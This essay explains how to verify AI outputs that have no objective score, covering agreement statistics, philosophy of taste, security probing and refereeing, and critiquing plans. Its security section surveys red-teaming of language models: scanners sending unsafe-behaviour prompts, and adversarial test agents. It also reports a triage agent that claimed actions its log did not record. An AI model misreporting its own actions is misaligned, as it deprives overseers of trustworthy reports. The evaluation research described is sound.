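# Verifying AI outputs that have no objective score, such as designs and strategies

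## What it means for a task to have no objective scoring function

Verifying an AI output means checking whether it is as good as it should be, using evidence that does not depend on the system's own claims. For some tasks this is nearly mechanical. Engineers can run a program, compare an answer with a known one, or put a proof through a proof checker. A page layout, a business strategy or a research proposal cannot be run or compared with an answer key. AI systems now produce many of these, and the people who commission them need a basis for deciding which to accept and which to send back.

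Take a sorting program, a landing page (the page a visitor reaches after clicking an advertisement) and a plan for entering a new market.

Anyone can test the sorting program by giving it lists and checking that each output contains exactly the items that went in, with no item smaller than the one before it. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, calls this kind of check functional correctness and gives the example of a greatest common divisor function, which must return 5 when given 15 and 20. A finite set of tests can miss a bug, but people agree on what counts as a pass.

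Tests can measure only part of what makes a company's landing page good. A script can confirm that the page loads, its links aren't broken and its form submits. After launch, the company can show two versions to random halves of its visitors and count the sign-ups, but a misleading headline may well get more of them. Neither test shows whether the page is well composed or whether visitors will still trust the company in a year.

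A reader of a market-entry plan can check the arithmetic, look up the tariffs it quotes and compare the staffing table with the budget. The plan can pass all these checks and still recommend the wrong country. A company that follows the plan sees the results some years later, but it never learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

The sorting program has a scoring function, which is a fixed procedure that scores an output without requiring anyone to exercise judgement. The landing page has scoring functions for some of its parts, and the market-entry plan has them for little more than its bookkeeping. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores an output or picks the better of two, can mark the plan out of ten in seconds, but the score still depends on judgement, now the model's rather than a person's. Huyen compares three software tools that all score an answer's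 "faithfulness" to its source. Their scores are not comparable because the tools use different scales (1 to 5, 0 or 1, and yes or no) and give their judges different instructions.

Many evaluators give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking an output. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats a rubric as a set of criteria written for one request, such as factual correctness, tone or presentation. A rubric breaks a large judgement into smaller questions, which may still require judgement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) audited 300 rubrics before building a test set for AI judges and found that most could be verified directly. It removed those that called for subjective preference, depended on missing outside information or bundled several independent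 conditions, because annotators could not label such criteria reproducibly.

### Measuring agreement between judges

When a task has no scoring function, people usually ask for a second opinion. The agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, can make the judges look more reliable than they are. Two judges who each approve nine pages in ten at random will agree on 82% of pages.

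Statisticians correct for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa does so for two judges:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each judge kept the same overall proportion of approvals but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also works with more than two judges and with missing verdicts.

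Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two categories. With "approve" and "reject" as the categories, their verdicts look like this:

| | Owen approves | Owen rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg approves | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meg rejects | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, or 60%. Meg approves 20% of the time and Owen 40%, so by chance both would approve 8% of items (0.2 × 0.4) and both would reject 48% (0.8 × 0.6), for a total of 56% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09. For Krippendorff's alpha, pooling all twenty verdicts (14 rejections and 6 approvals) gives an expected disagreement of 0.442. Observed disagreement is 0.4, so alpha is 0.095. Both scores are low because Meg and Owen each reject most items,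 and they agree only slightly more often than those rejection rates would produce by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make judges look much less consistent. Huyen cites a well-known 2023 result that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time, on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which judges compare chatbot answers. Neither figure is corrected for chance. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), human judges on the same benchmark agreed in 82.7% of cases, but their alpha was 0.478, far below the 0.8 that researchers usually require. The correction can also reverse a ranking. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 90.8% of verdicts in one dataset and 83.7% in another, but their kappa was lower in the first (0.453) than in the second (0.491).

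*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that raw agreement is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for all 21 AI judges it covers on MT-Bench. A judge with 85% agreement there has a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to an even mix of verdicts, but that cannot be right under the standard formula for kappa. If three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be only a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 requires chance agreement of around 71%, which happens only when one verdict is much more common than the others.

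When nearly every case gets the same verdict, chance-corrected measures such as kappa and alpha can be low or unstable even though the judges almost always agree. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside them. Readers need both, and preferably the share of each verdict as well.

An agreement score can depend more on whom the judge is compared with than on the formula used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an AI judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%. High agreement also doesn't show that the judges are right, since two judges who make the same mistakes can score a perfect 1.

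Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that expert annotators of creative writing reach a kappa of only about 0.6. That kappa could result from experts applying a shared standard inconsistently or from each applying a different standard without error.

### Four reasons a score may be missing

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) observes that automatic checking fails for most real-world tasks. It fails for different reasons in different settings, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

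Sometimes the outcome comes late and nobody can rerun the case. Huyen points out that it is easier to see who won a game of chess than to say how strong one move was. Chess players can at least play the position again, but a company can enter a market such as Brazil only once. Even a quick outcome can have several causes. If purchases rise after a shop changes its recommendations, the cause may be a promotion that ran the same week, so Huyen advises a randomised comparison of the old and new versions. A company can't test its strategy this way because there is no second company to serve as the control.

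In other tasks, people know the criteria but cannot compute them. An editor can say that a clear explanation needs steps in the right order, terms defined before they are used, and an example where the reader would otherwise get lost, but no program measures clarity from that list. Rubrics help most with these tasks because the criteria already exist and the hard part is applying them.

Experts may also share a standard but apply it differently. Insurance underwriters agree that a premium should match the risk. *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Nesterak's interview with the psychologist, cites a finding from *Noise*, Kahneman's book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Executives expected their underwriters to vary by about 10% on the same case, but the actual figure was about 55%. Kahneman calls this noise, which he defines as "unwanted variability". An organisation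 can measure it without knowing any right answers by giving one realistic case to a group of interchangeable staff and seeing how much their answers vary. In his account, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Averaging several independent judgments reduces the noise but not any bias the judges share.

Finally, the standard may vary with the person or the purpose. Kahneman leaves such cases out of his definition of noise, and told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Averaging does harm in these cases. If one reviewer judges a design for a toy shop and another judges it for a bank, the average of their verdicts is of no use to either client.

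Verdicts can vary because judges apply a standard inconsistently or because the standard itself varies. The verdicts look the same in both cases, but an evaluator can often tell which is the cause. One check is to add the client, audience and purpose to the brief and ask the judges again. If the disagreement disappears, it came from different assumptions about the job. Another check is to show the same judge the same work a month later, under the same brief. A judge who reverses the verdict for no reason is applying the standard inconsistently.

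Real tasks do not fit neatly under these headings. Text contrast on a web page, for example, falls under none of them. A formula compares the brightness of the text and its background, and under the usual accessibility guidelines the ratio should be at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Checking a page against that threshold takes no judgement, although someone had to use judgement to choose it.

Designers judge page composition mostly by criteria that nobody can compute, though they can name them, such as balance, grouping and what the viewer notices first. Designers also differ in how much weight they give each criterion, and a tax form calls for different weights than a festival poster, so three of the four reasons apply at once.

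A takeover bid is a clear example of a decision whose outcome is known only years later. The bidder's shareholders broadly agree on the standard, which is whether the company gains more than it pays, and in ten years an accountant could put rough figures on it. But no one can observe how the company would have done if it had bid less or not bid at all.

The standard for judging a design depends on its purpose, and much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose is fixed. For example, bouncing orange letters might make an excellent logo for a trampoline park, but designers who disagree about almost everything else can be expected to agree that they are wrong for an undertaker.

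### Subjective, uncertain and context-dependent judgements

People tend to call all of these judgements subjective, which runs together three different conditions.

A judgement is uncertain when a fact would settle it but nobody has that fact yet, as with whether a takeover will pay for itself. A judgement is context-dependent when the right answer changes with the client, purpose, audience or situation, as the correct dose of a drug changes with the patient's weight and kidney function. Neither of these examples is a matter of opinion. A judgement is subjective when the answer depends on the judge's own preferences or makeup, so that two people with the same information and the same brief can differ without either being mistaken.

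A judgement can depend on context and still have one right answer in each context. "This logo is good" is incomplete until someone says who the logo is for, such as an undertaker's customers. Without that information, two designers who disagree may simply have different jobs in mind, and an evaluator who treats their disagreement as a matter of taste will stop looking for what is missing. It is also a mistake to assume that a sufficiently detailed brief removes every difference of opinion. Philosophers have long debated whether it could, and the answer determines how far a panel of experts can replace a scoring function.

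### Hume's critics and faultless disagreement

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* with the sceptic's case. The sceptic argues that only one of a thousand different opinions on a subject is true, because opinions refer to something outside themselves, whereas feelings do not. A thousand different feelings about one poem are therefore all correct, and looking for the real beauty is as pointless as looking for the real sweet or the real bitter.

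Hume answers that nobody behaves as if all tastes were equal. A reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is ignored. The equality of tastes seems plausible only when the works are close in merit. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. General rules of art, drawn from works that have pleased people across ages and countries, serve the same purpose in criticism as the key.

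Hume's standard is therefore the joint verdict of good critics, who have strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. This standard already allows for context, because freedom from prejudice includes taking the right point of view. A critic who reads a speech from another age must put himself in the place of its intended audience, and must judge every work by its purpose, whether to persuade, instruct or please.

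Philosophers have objected that Hume's argument is circular because it defines good art as what true critics endorse, and true critics as those who endorse good art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that more recent readers see a regress instead. Hume's five marks of a true critic identify critics independently of what they endorse, but someone must then judge whether a given critic is delicate or practised enough. Hume calls these questions of fact, open to argument and evidence like any others. His reply has some force for both AI judges and human panels, since an evaluator can test a judge for practice or prejudice without first settling which designs are best. Time is a harder problem for anyone borrowing the scheme, because on the encyclopedia's reading the standard is the consensus of qualified judges over generations and across cultures, and a new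 landing page has no such record.

Hume also doesn't expect the critics to agree on everything. When they differ in temperament, age or country, their disagreement can be "blameless on both sides". A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard exists for correcting him.

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Max Kölbel defines that remainder exactly, as a case where one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks the reverse, and both know the paintings well. Most people would say that neither is at fault, but a short proof seems to rule this out. If Matisse is better, Felicity's belief is false, and if he is not, Olivia's is. A false belief is a mistake, so either way one of them has made a mistake.

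Realists accept the proof and say that one of the two is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that the plain version of this view ignores a difference everyone observes, which is that a dispute over how many people are in a room calls for a recount, unlike a dispute over whether sardines are tasty. The view that Olivia and Felicity are only reporting their own preferences, and so do not disagree, has trouble explaining changes of mind. Suppose someone admires Matisse on Monday but changes her mind by Wednesday after studying the paintings. She will want to say that her Monday opinion was false, while it remains true that she preferred him on Monday. She could not say both if the opinion were only a report of the preference. Kölbel instead relativises the rule about mistakes. A person errs by believing what is untrue from his or her own perspective, and on some subjects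 perspectives legitimately differ.

The question remains open. Zouhar's *In Search of Faultless Disagreement* (2014) examines three notions of disagreement and finds none that lets both sides be correct. Schafer's *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (2011) argues that the sort of faultlessness people have in mind is compatible with realism.

An evaluator can do much of the work without settling this dispute, because each side concedes a lot to the other. Hume grants that some differences are blameless. Kölbel grants that many disputes about taste involve plain error, as when a man ranks two film actresses but has forgotten what one of them looked like. A panel that has read the undertaker's brief can therefore reject the bouncing orange letters for reasons that any competent designer should accept. If the panel then splits between two sober designs, one with serifs and one without,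 and still disagrees after looking again, the evaluator should report the split instead of averaging it into a score.

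## How probing and refereeing verify findings in security and risk assessment

No scoring function measures how secure a program or a cipher is, so security researchers check one claimed flaw at a time. In adversarial probing, a prober, either a person or a model, searches for a case where the system fails. The prober backs each claim with a demonstration, meaning evidence that anyone can repeat to settle the matter, and a separate referee decides whether the claim stands.

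Suppose a tester tells the developers of a photo viewer that a certain image file crashes it. The tester attaches the file and notes the version of the program. A second person, the referee, opens the file on a clean computer. If the viewer crashes, the referee accepts the finding. If the viewer still shows the picture normally after several attempts, the referee rejects the finding or asks for more detail. If it crashes only with an optional plug-in on, the referee marks the finding conditional and records the condition, because only people who use the plug-in are at risk. The referee doesn't need to know how the tester found the file, or to be skilled enough to have found it.

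### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check who sent it. Its designers built it to withstand future quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model did not specialize in this branch of cryptography.

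Anyone who recovers a signer's secret key can forge that person's signature, so the finding is easy to test. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's code starts from the public half of a key, works out a substitute for the secret half and signs a message with it. The competition's reference software, which isn't Anthropic's, then checks the signature. A run takes a little under four hours on a 96-core server. Referees can generate a new key for the test so that the prober can't prepare the answer in advance.

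Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers had every reason to look for a mistake, but on 29 July they confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

The demonstration covers only part of the finding. It works on HAWK-256, a reduced version that the designers published as a target for attackers, and cuts the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The estimates for the two full-size versions also fell, but both attacks still require far too much computation for anyone to run. For those versions, the finding rests on a proof in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), which relates the difficulty of recovering a key to the key's size. A proof can be as conclusive as a forged signature, but it takes a specialist to check it.

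### Checking in stages

A prober working on ordinary software may produce dozens of candidate flaws, and the referee can't always test each one by running the code. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, therefore check candidates in stages. Their system, InfraScope, starts from a publicly known flaw in one piece of AI software, such as a training framework, and looks for flaws of the same kind in similar projects. One AI agent describes the known flaw in general terms, another searches the new project, and a third verifies the results.

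The verifying agent begins by reading the code. It checks whether an outsider's input can reach the weak point and whether anything blocks it on the way. It then gives one of four verdicts:

- *exploitable*, if the code supports a concrete attack;
- *conditionally exploitable*, if an attack works only when the input meets stated conditions;
- *library risk*, if the project relies on a risky component but offers no way to exploit it;
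- *non-exploitable*, if the attack path doesn't exist or a protection blocks it.

If the flaw looks exploitable and the project is safe to set up, the agent writes a minimal demonstration and runs it in an isolated container. It retries when a run fails for an incidental reason, such as a missing component. If the agent can't run a demonstration, the report lists the unresolved conditions. In a test on 20 projects, 24 of the 31 candidates InfraScope reported were genuine.

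Dong and colleagues considered having an AI judge review the candidates instead, but they argue that the candidate report can bias such a judge and that invented details are hard to spot without going back to the code. Their own verifier is not fully independent either, since the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, drives both the search and the verification. Its independence comes from the container, a safeguard that a verdict based on reading alone lacks. The demonstration either reaches the weak point or fails to, regardless of the model's own verdict.

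### When the target returns misleading evidence

A demonstration is only as reliable as the evidence that the system under test returns. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how false evidence affects penetration-testing agents, which are AI agents that attack a system with its owner's permission and report the flaws they find. The target was a practice web shop with deliberate security flaws. A relay between the agent and the shop altered certain responses so that a real flaw appeared to be absent. The flaw remained, and every test left at least one way to discover it.

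The study compared 225 pairs of runs across five models. In each pair, one run received honest responses and the other received altered ones. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained the evidence and reported the flaw, and the record of its actions supported the report.

| Flaw in the shop | What the altered response showed | Success with honest responses | Success with altered responses |
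|---|---|---|---|
| One customer can read another's basket | The basket appeared to be the customer's own, on the first two attempts | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A login token contains password data | The token lacked the data, on the first login only | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| A form passes database commands through (SQL injection) | An error or an empty result, on every matching request | 44.0% | 0% |

An agent could get past the false basket or token by trying again, but retrying the SQL injection produced the same false response. The agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the unaltered runs, many of them repeats, and never recovered the proof, even in the 19 of 75 altered runs where they tried a different kind of test. Repetition therefore helps only if at least one attempt uses evidence that the deception doesn't affect.

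A referee with a direct connection to the shop could have confirmed the SQL injection flaw, but only if an agent had reported it. Refereeing can remove false findings, but it can't recover flaws that the prober missed.

### Four conditions

These cases suggest several conditions for the procedure to work. People must be able to recognise a flaw when they see it, and others must be able to reproduce it. The referee's check must take less effort than the search and be independent of the prober. If a capable prober searches and finds no flaw, that must count as some evidence that the system is sound.

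People can recognise a flaw only if they already agree on what counts as failure. Everyone involved with HAWK accepted that a signature scheme fails if an outsider can sign for someone else, so nobody needed to argue about whether a forged signature mattered. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, observes that many recent AI results in mathematics are similarly easy to recognise because they come with either a machine-checkable proof of a well-understood theorem or a simple counterexample that anyone can compute.

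If nobody can reproduce a flaw by running something, the referee has to follow the prober's reasoning. In July 2025 three researchers claimed an attack on RYDE, another candidate in the NIST competition. Their cost estimate relied on an unproved assumption, or heuristic, about how a system of equations behaves. About two weeks later, after discussions with RYDE's designers, Sauerbier Couvée (2025) wrote in *New hybrid attack on RYDE round 2* that the heuristic needed correcting, that the team could not currently support its claimed costs, and that RYDE's parameters were still secure.

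How hard a finding is to check depends heavily on whether there is something to run. Alongside the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can carry out the whole attack, because it would require 2^105 encrypted messages of the attacker's choosing. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, although Anthropic notes that they were not cryptographers. Cryptography Engineering calls checking the HAWK attack "extremely easy" and says subtler speed-ups like the AES one are much harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert must still confirm that the theorem means what the prober says it means.

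A demonstration also moves much of the work of verification from the referee to the prober. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 300 runs in which a model searched open-source software for flaws. Testing a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as many resources as coming up with one. In an average run, the model suspected 32 flaws and began testing 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of the tests it started. A referee who accepts any plausible report has to investigate all of these suspicions, most of which would never arrive if the referee insisted on a demonstration.

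The condition about failed searches is the weakest of the four. Cryptographers do rely on it, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that confidence in a scheme grows with each attack it survives. How much it should grow depends on how likely the prober was to find a flaw if one existed. Call that probability d, and let p be the probability of a flaw before the search. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a flaw as

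p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 50%, a failed search lowers the probability of a flaw to about 17% when the prober would find four flaws in five (d = 0.8), but only to about 47% when the prober would find one in ten.

But nobody knows d. The HAWK scheme had survived two years of expert review. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry could halve the scheme's security. They thought it plausible that any remaining symmetries would be no easier to exploit, and concluded that their work provided confidence in the assumption behind HAWK. Fourteen months later, Anthropic published an attack that used a symmetry that was easier to exploit. NIST had been cautious, and a statement quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, described HAWK's security assumptions as "relatively novel".

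Several failed searches are weaker evidence than the formula suggests if the probers all share a blind spot. How the searches failed also matters. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". Reading those attacks might have made someone worried about HAWK, even though simply counting them as failures would have raised confidence in it.

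A prober may also report failure after barely searching. In its early runs on AES, Mythos Preview responded that the cipher was too well studied for it to find anything. It found the faster attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new. Other searches run out of resources. When Zhang and colleagues seeded 33 open-source projects with harmless code that looked vulnerable, five models with fixed budgets found 39% to 60% fewer of the real flaws. A count of reported flaws would have made the projects look safer, although they were not.

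### Where judgement enters

A referee can confirm a flaw without settling how much it matters. The forged signature proved that the attack on HAWK worked, but whether the scheme was still worth standardising was a matter of judgement. HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the size of its parameters. They withdrew it because the larger version would have been too inefficient to compete, though Ducas maintains that the scheme was not completely broken.

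Security teams often rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. A fixed formula produces the same score whenever the inputs are the same, but analysts supply those inputs by answering questions such as how complex the attack is and whether a victim has to do anything for it to succeed. Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of these questions inconsistently for common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey of 59 of these users, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated, which differences between analysts can't explain.

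Deciding whether an attack succeeded sometimes takes judgement. Vulnerability scanners for language models send prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour and report the percentage that succeed. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much that percentage depends on the evaluator that labels each response. They ran the open-source scanner Garak on three models and labelled the same responses with both Garak's own evaluators and an AI judge. Most of Garak's evaluators follow simple rules, such as searching for phrases that signal a refusal. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

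Erez and colleagues then had another AI model label the responses in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier labels. Garak's evaluators agreed with this verifier 72% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with it 89% of the time. These figures measure agreement with an AI model, though the paper describes the difference as a gain in accuracy. The evidence that the verifier is right comes from 200 responses that one author labelled by hand, of which the verifier matched 93%.

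Garak's own evaluators did better than the AI judge in four of the 22 categories. In the category that tests whether a model will engage with controversial topics, no evaluator agreed with the verifier more than 62.5% of the time. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every evaluator does badly, the definition of a successful attack may be unclear. If so, the remedy is to rewrite the definition or drop the test.

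Assessments of social harm depend on this kind of labelling throughout. In *HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), simulated users question a language model on subjects such as medicine and law, and an auditor model uses a list of hazards to decide whether each response is harmful. The study reports that adversarial users raise the overall risk 4.3-fold compared with a baseline in which simulated users question the model with all its safety filters in place. A different auditor might produce a different figure from the same responses.

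ProofAgent Harness, a tool for testing AI agents, combines probing with a panel of AI jurors. Bousetouane (2026), who works for the company that develops the tool, describes the procedure in *ProofAgent Harness*. One agent plans the test, and a second conducts a long conversation designed to make the agent under test fail. The second agent doesn't score the conversation. Three jurors read the finished transcript, one instructed to be rigorous, one lenient and one contrarian. Each juror gives a score from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety and resistance to manipulation, and cites the turns that support each score.

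If the scores on a measure are too far apart, the jurors read one another's reasons and vote again. The final score is the median, and the tool calculates confidence as one minus a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Scores of 8, 7 and 3 would give a result of 7 with a confidence of 0.5. High confidence means that the jurors agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because all three run on the same underlying model and, after a second vote, have read one another's arguments.

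Some of the tool's findings take little judgement to confirm. In one test, a medical triage agent said it had escalated a case and added a clinical note, but the log recorded neither action. Other findings depend on the model that runs the test. One customer support agent scored 6.6 when a large model ran the test and 9.0 when a small one did. The same model conducts the conversation and supplies the jurors, so the small model may have asked easier questions, marked more generously, or both. Bousetouane recommends having the stronger model rescore such cases. That would show whether the two models mark the same transcript differently, but not which is right.

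## What a successful objection proves about a plan or a design

An objection to a business plan or a page layout can be true even though the plan or layout is good. Critics can rarely produce evidence against either that is as conclusive as a forged signature is against a document.

Objections to a plan or design can be decisive, weighable or matters of taste. A decisive objection shows that the work breaks a constraint its owner has set, contradicts itself or depends on a false premise. A weighable objection identifies a real drawback that a benefit may outweigh. A matter of taste reflects only the critic's preference. Only decisive objections resemble security findings, because a referee can rule on them using evidence that anyone can recheck.

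### Six objections to a market-entry plan

Suppose an AI system writes a one-page plan for a Belgian maker of electric cargo bikes that wants to sell in Portugal. Under the plan, the company would open a showroom in Lisbon in March and use a distributor in the rest of the country. It would price its bikes 15% above rival models, on the grounds that no rival in Lisbon repairs bikes at customers' homes. The company's board has capped first-year spending at €2 million. A critic raises six objections to the plan.

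| Objection | Kind | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The budget lines (€700,000, €900,000 and €650,000) add up to €2.25 million | Decisive: broken constraint | The board's written limit and a calculator |
| The showroom opens in March but its lease starts in May | Decisive: contradiction | The two dates in the plan |
| A rival in Lisbon already offers home repairs | Decisive: false premise | A repair booked with the rival |
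| The distributor takes 30% of sales | Weighable | The cost of an in-house sales team and a sales forecast |
| Starting in one city gives rivals time to respond | Weighable | Rivals' past response times, which inform the decision without settling it |
| The slogan is dull | Taste | None, unless a customer test shows a difference |

A referee could rule on the budget and the lease in minutes. The claim about home repairs needs more care, because a false statement is decisive only if the recommendation depends on it. The referee can test this by deleting the statement and checking whether the rest of the plan still follows. Here, the deletion removes the only justification for the 15% premium, so the referee should uphold the objection. If the plan had mentioned home repairs only in passing, the critic would have found a mistake that didn't undermine the recommendation.

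Portugal may still be the right market even if the referee upholds all three decisive objections, because the company could rent a smaller showroom, open in May and drop the premium. A plan with no arithmetic errors may send the company to a country where nobody wants a cargo bike. Counting upheld objections is therefore a poor way to rank plans, since the count mostly reflects how carefully their details were worked out.

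Evidence can only partly settle a weighable objection such as the distributor's fee. The distributor takes 30% of sales, so if an in-house team would cost €600,000 a year, the distributor is cheaper as long as annual sales outside Lisbon stay below €2 million. Anyone can check this calculation, but applying it depends on a sales forecast that can't be checked until the bikes are on sale. The calculation also leaves out the value of dealing with customers directly.

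The objection to starting in one city is that it gives rivals a few extra months. How much that matters depends on how much the board is willing to lose. A small launch limits the damage if demand is weak, and a cautious board may gladly accept that trade.

New evidence can also turn one kind of objection into another. If customers in a test forget the slogan more often than an alternative, its dullness becomes a drawback the company can weigh. If the two slogans do equally well, the company can let whoever runs the brand choose.

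Decisive objections meet the first two conditions for refereeing, which are that people can recognise a flaw and that others can reproduce it. Objections that must be weighed meet these conditions only in part, because two referees can confirm the same drawback and still disagree about how much it matters.

In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (Platt, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o assessed thirty open-source websites three times each against ten widely used rules of thumb for usability. It was fairly consistent about whether a problem was present, but less so about how severe it was. Consistent judgments can still be wrong. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), 24.3% of the issues that the model reported were false positives. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but whichever model raises an objection, the referee should check it against the page itself instead of asking a second model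 whether it sounds right.

### When the apparent flaw is intended

The organisers of a noise music festival commission a website and ask for a page as abrasive as the music. The designer sets red text on green in a default system font, runs headlines across photographs and leaves large parts of the page empty. The page would fail several items on a usability checklist, but the clashing colours fit the organisers' request.

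That answers the complaint that the page is ugly, but not every complaint. If visitors can't find the button to buy tickets, the festival loses sales, which its organisers didn't intend. A referee can test this by asking ten likely festival-goers to buy a ticket and watching where they get stuck. And if the organisers have promised to meet accessibility guidelines, text with too little contrast breaks a constraint, whatever the style.

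A designer can call any mistake deliberate once someone has spotted it, so the client should write down the intended effects before the critic starts work. This matters even more when an AI system made the page, because a model can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. Any explanation the model gives after receiving the objection also needs to be verified.

A referee needs the brief to judge whether a choice that someone objects to in a business plan is a mistake. Selling bikes at a loss for a year, for example, is a mistake in one plan but the intended strategy in another.

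### Do harsher critics judge better?

Suppose half of all plans are bad, and a critic raises a serious objection to 90% of the bad ones and 70% of the good ones. Out of 100 bad plans and 100 good ones, the critic objects to 90 bad plans and 70 good ones. A plan that draws an objection therefore has a 90 in 160 chance of being bad, or 56%, up from 50% before the objection.

*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) lists the criticisms that language models made most often of academic papers. Too little empirical evidence, limited generalisability and narrow scope rank near the top. These are stock objections that almost any paper deserves to some degree, just as almost any market-entry plan could be accused of underestimating its competitors.

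The best evidence on how well AI critics separate good work from bad comes from research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness (whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis) and dropped those with middling scores. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 rated high for soundness and 458 rated low.

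Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the harsh one told the model to answer "low" unless the idea and experiments were clearly strong. The table gives the average results. Its last two rows are calculated with Bayes' rule for a proposal that starts with an even chance of being unsound.

| | Standard prompt | Harsh prompt |
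|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound proposals approved (false positives) | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Difference between the two | 17.8 points | 16.3 points |
| Chance of being unsound after a rejection | 76% | 56% |
| Chance of being unsound after an approval | 45% | 35% |

The models approve nearly everything under the standard prompt, so their approval is very weak evidence. A rejection under the harsh prompt is also very weak evidence, because it moves even odds only to 56%, the same amount as the imaginary critic's objections do.

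The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had seen the results and the models had not. To check the labels, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study doesn't establish how well a second researcher would have done. The strongest models it tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

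A judge that rejects more has not necessarily become better at telling good from bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates the two possibilities with signal detection theory, which treats a judge as approving whenever the evidence in favour of a proposal passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart good and bad proposals lie on the judge's scale of evidence:

d′ = z(share of good proposals approved) − z(share of bad proposals approved)

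The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but, in the simplest version of the theory, leaves d′ unchanged.

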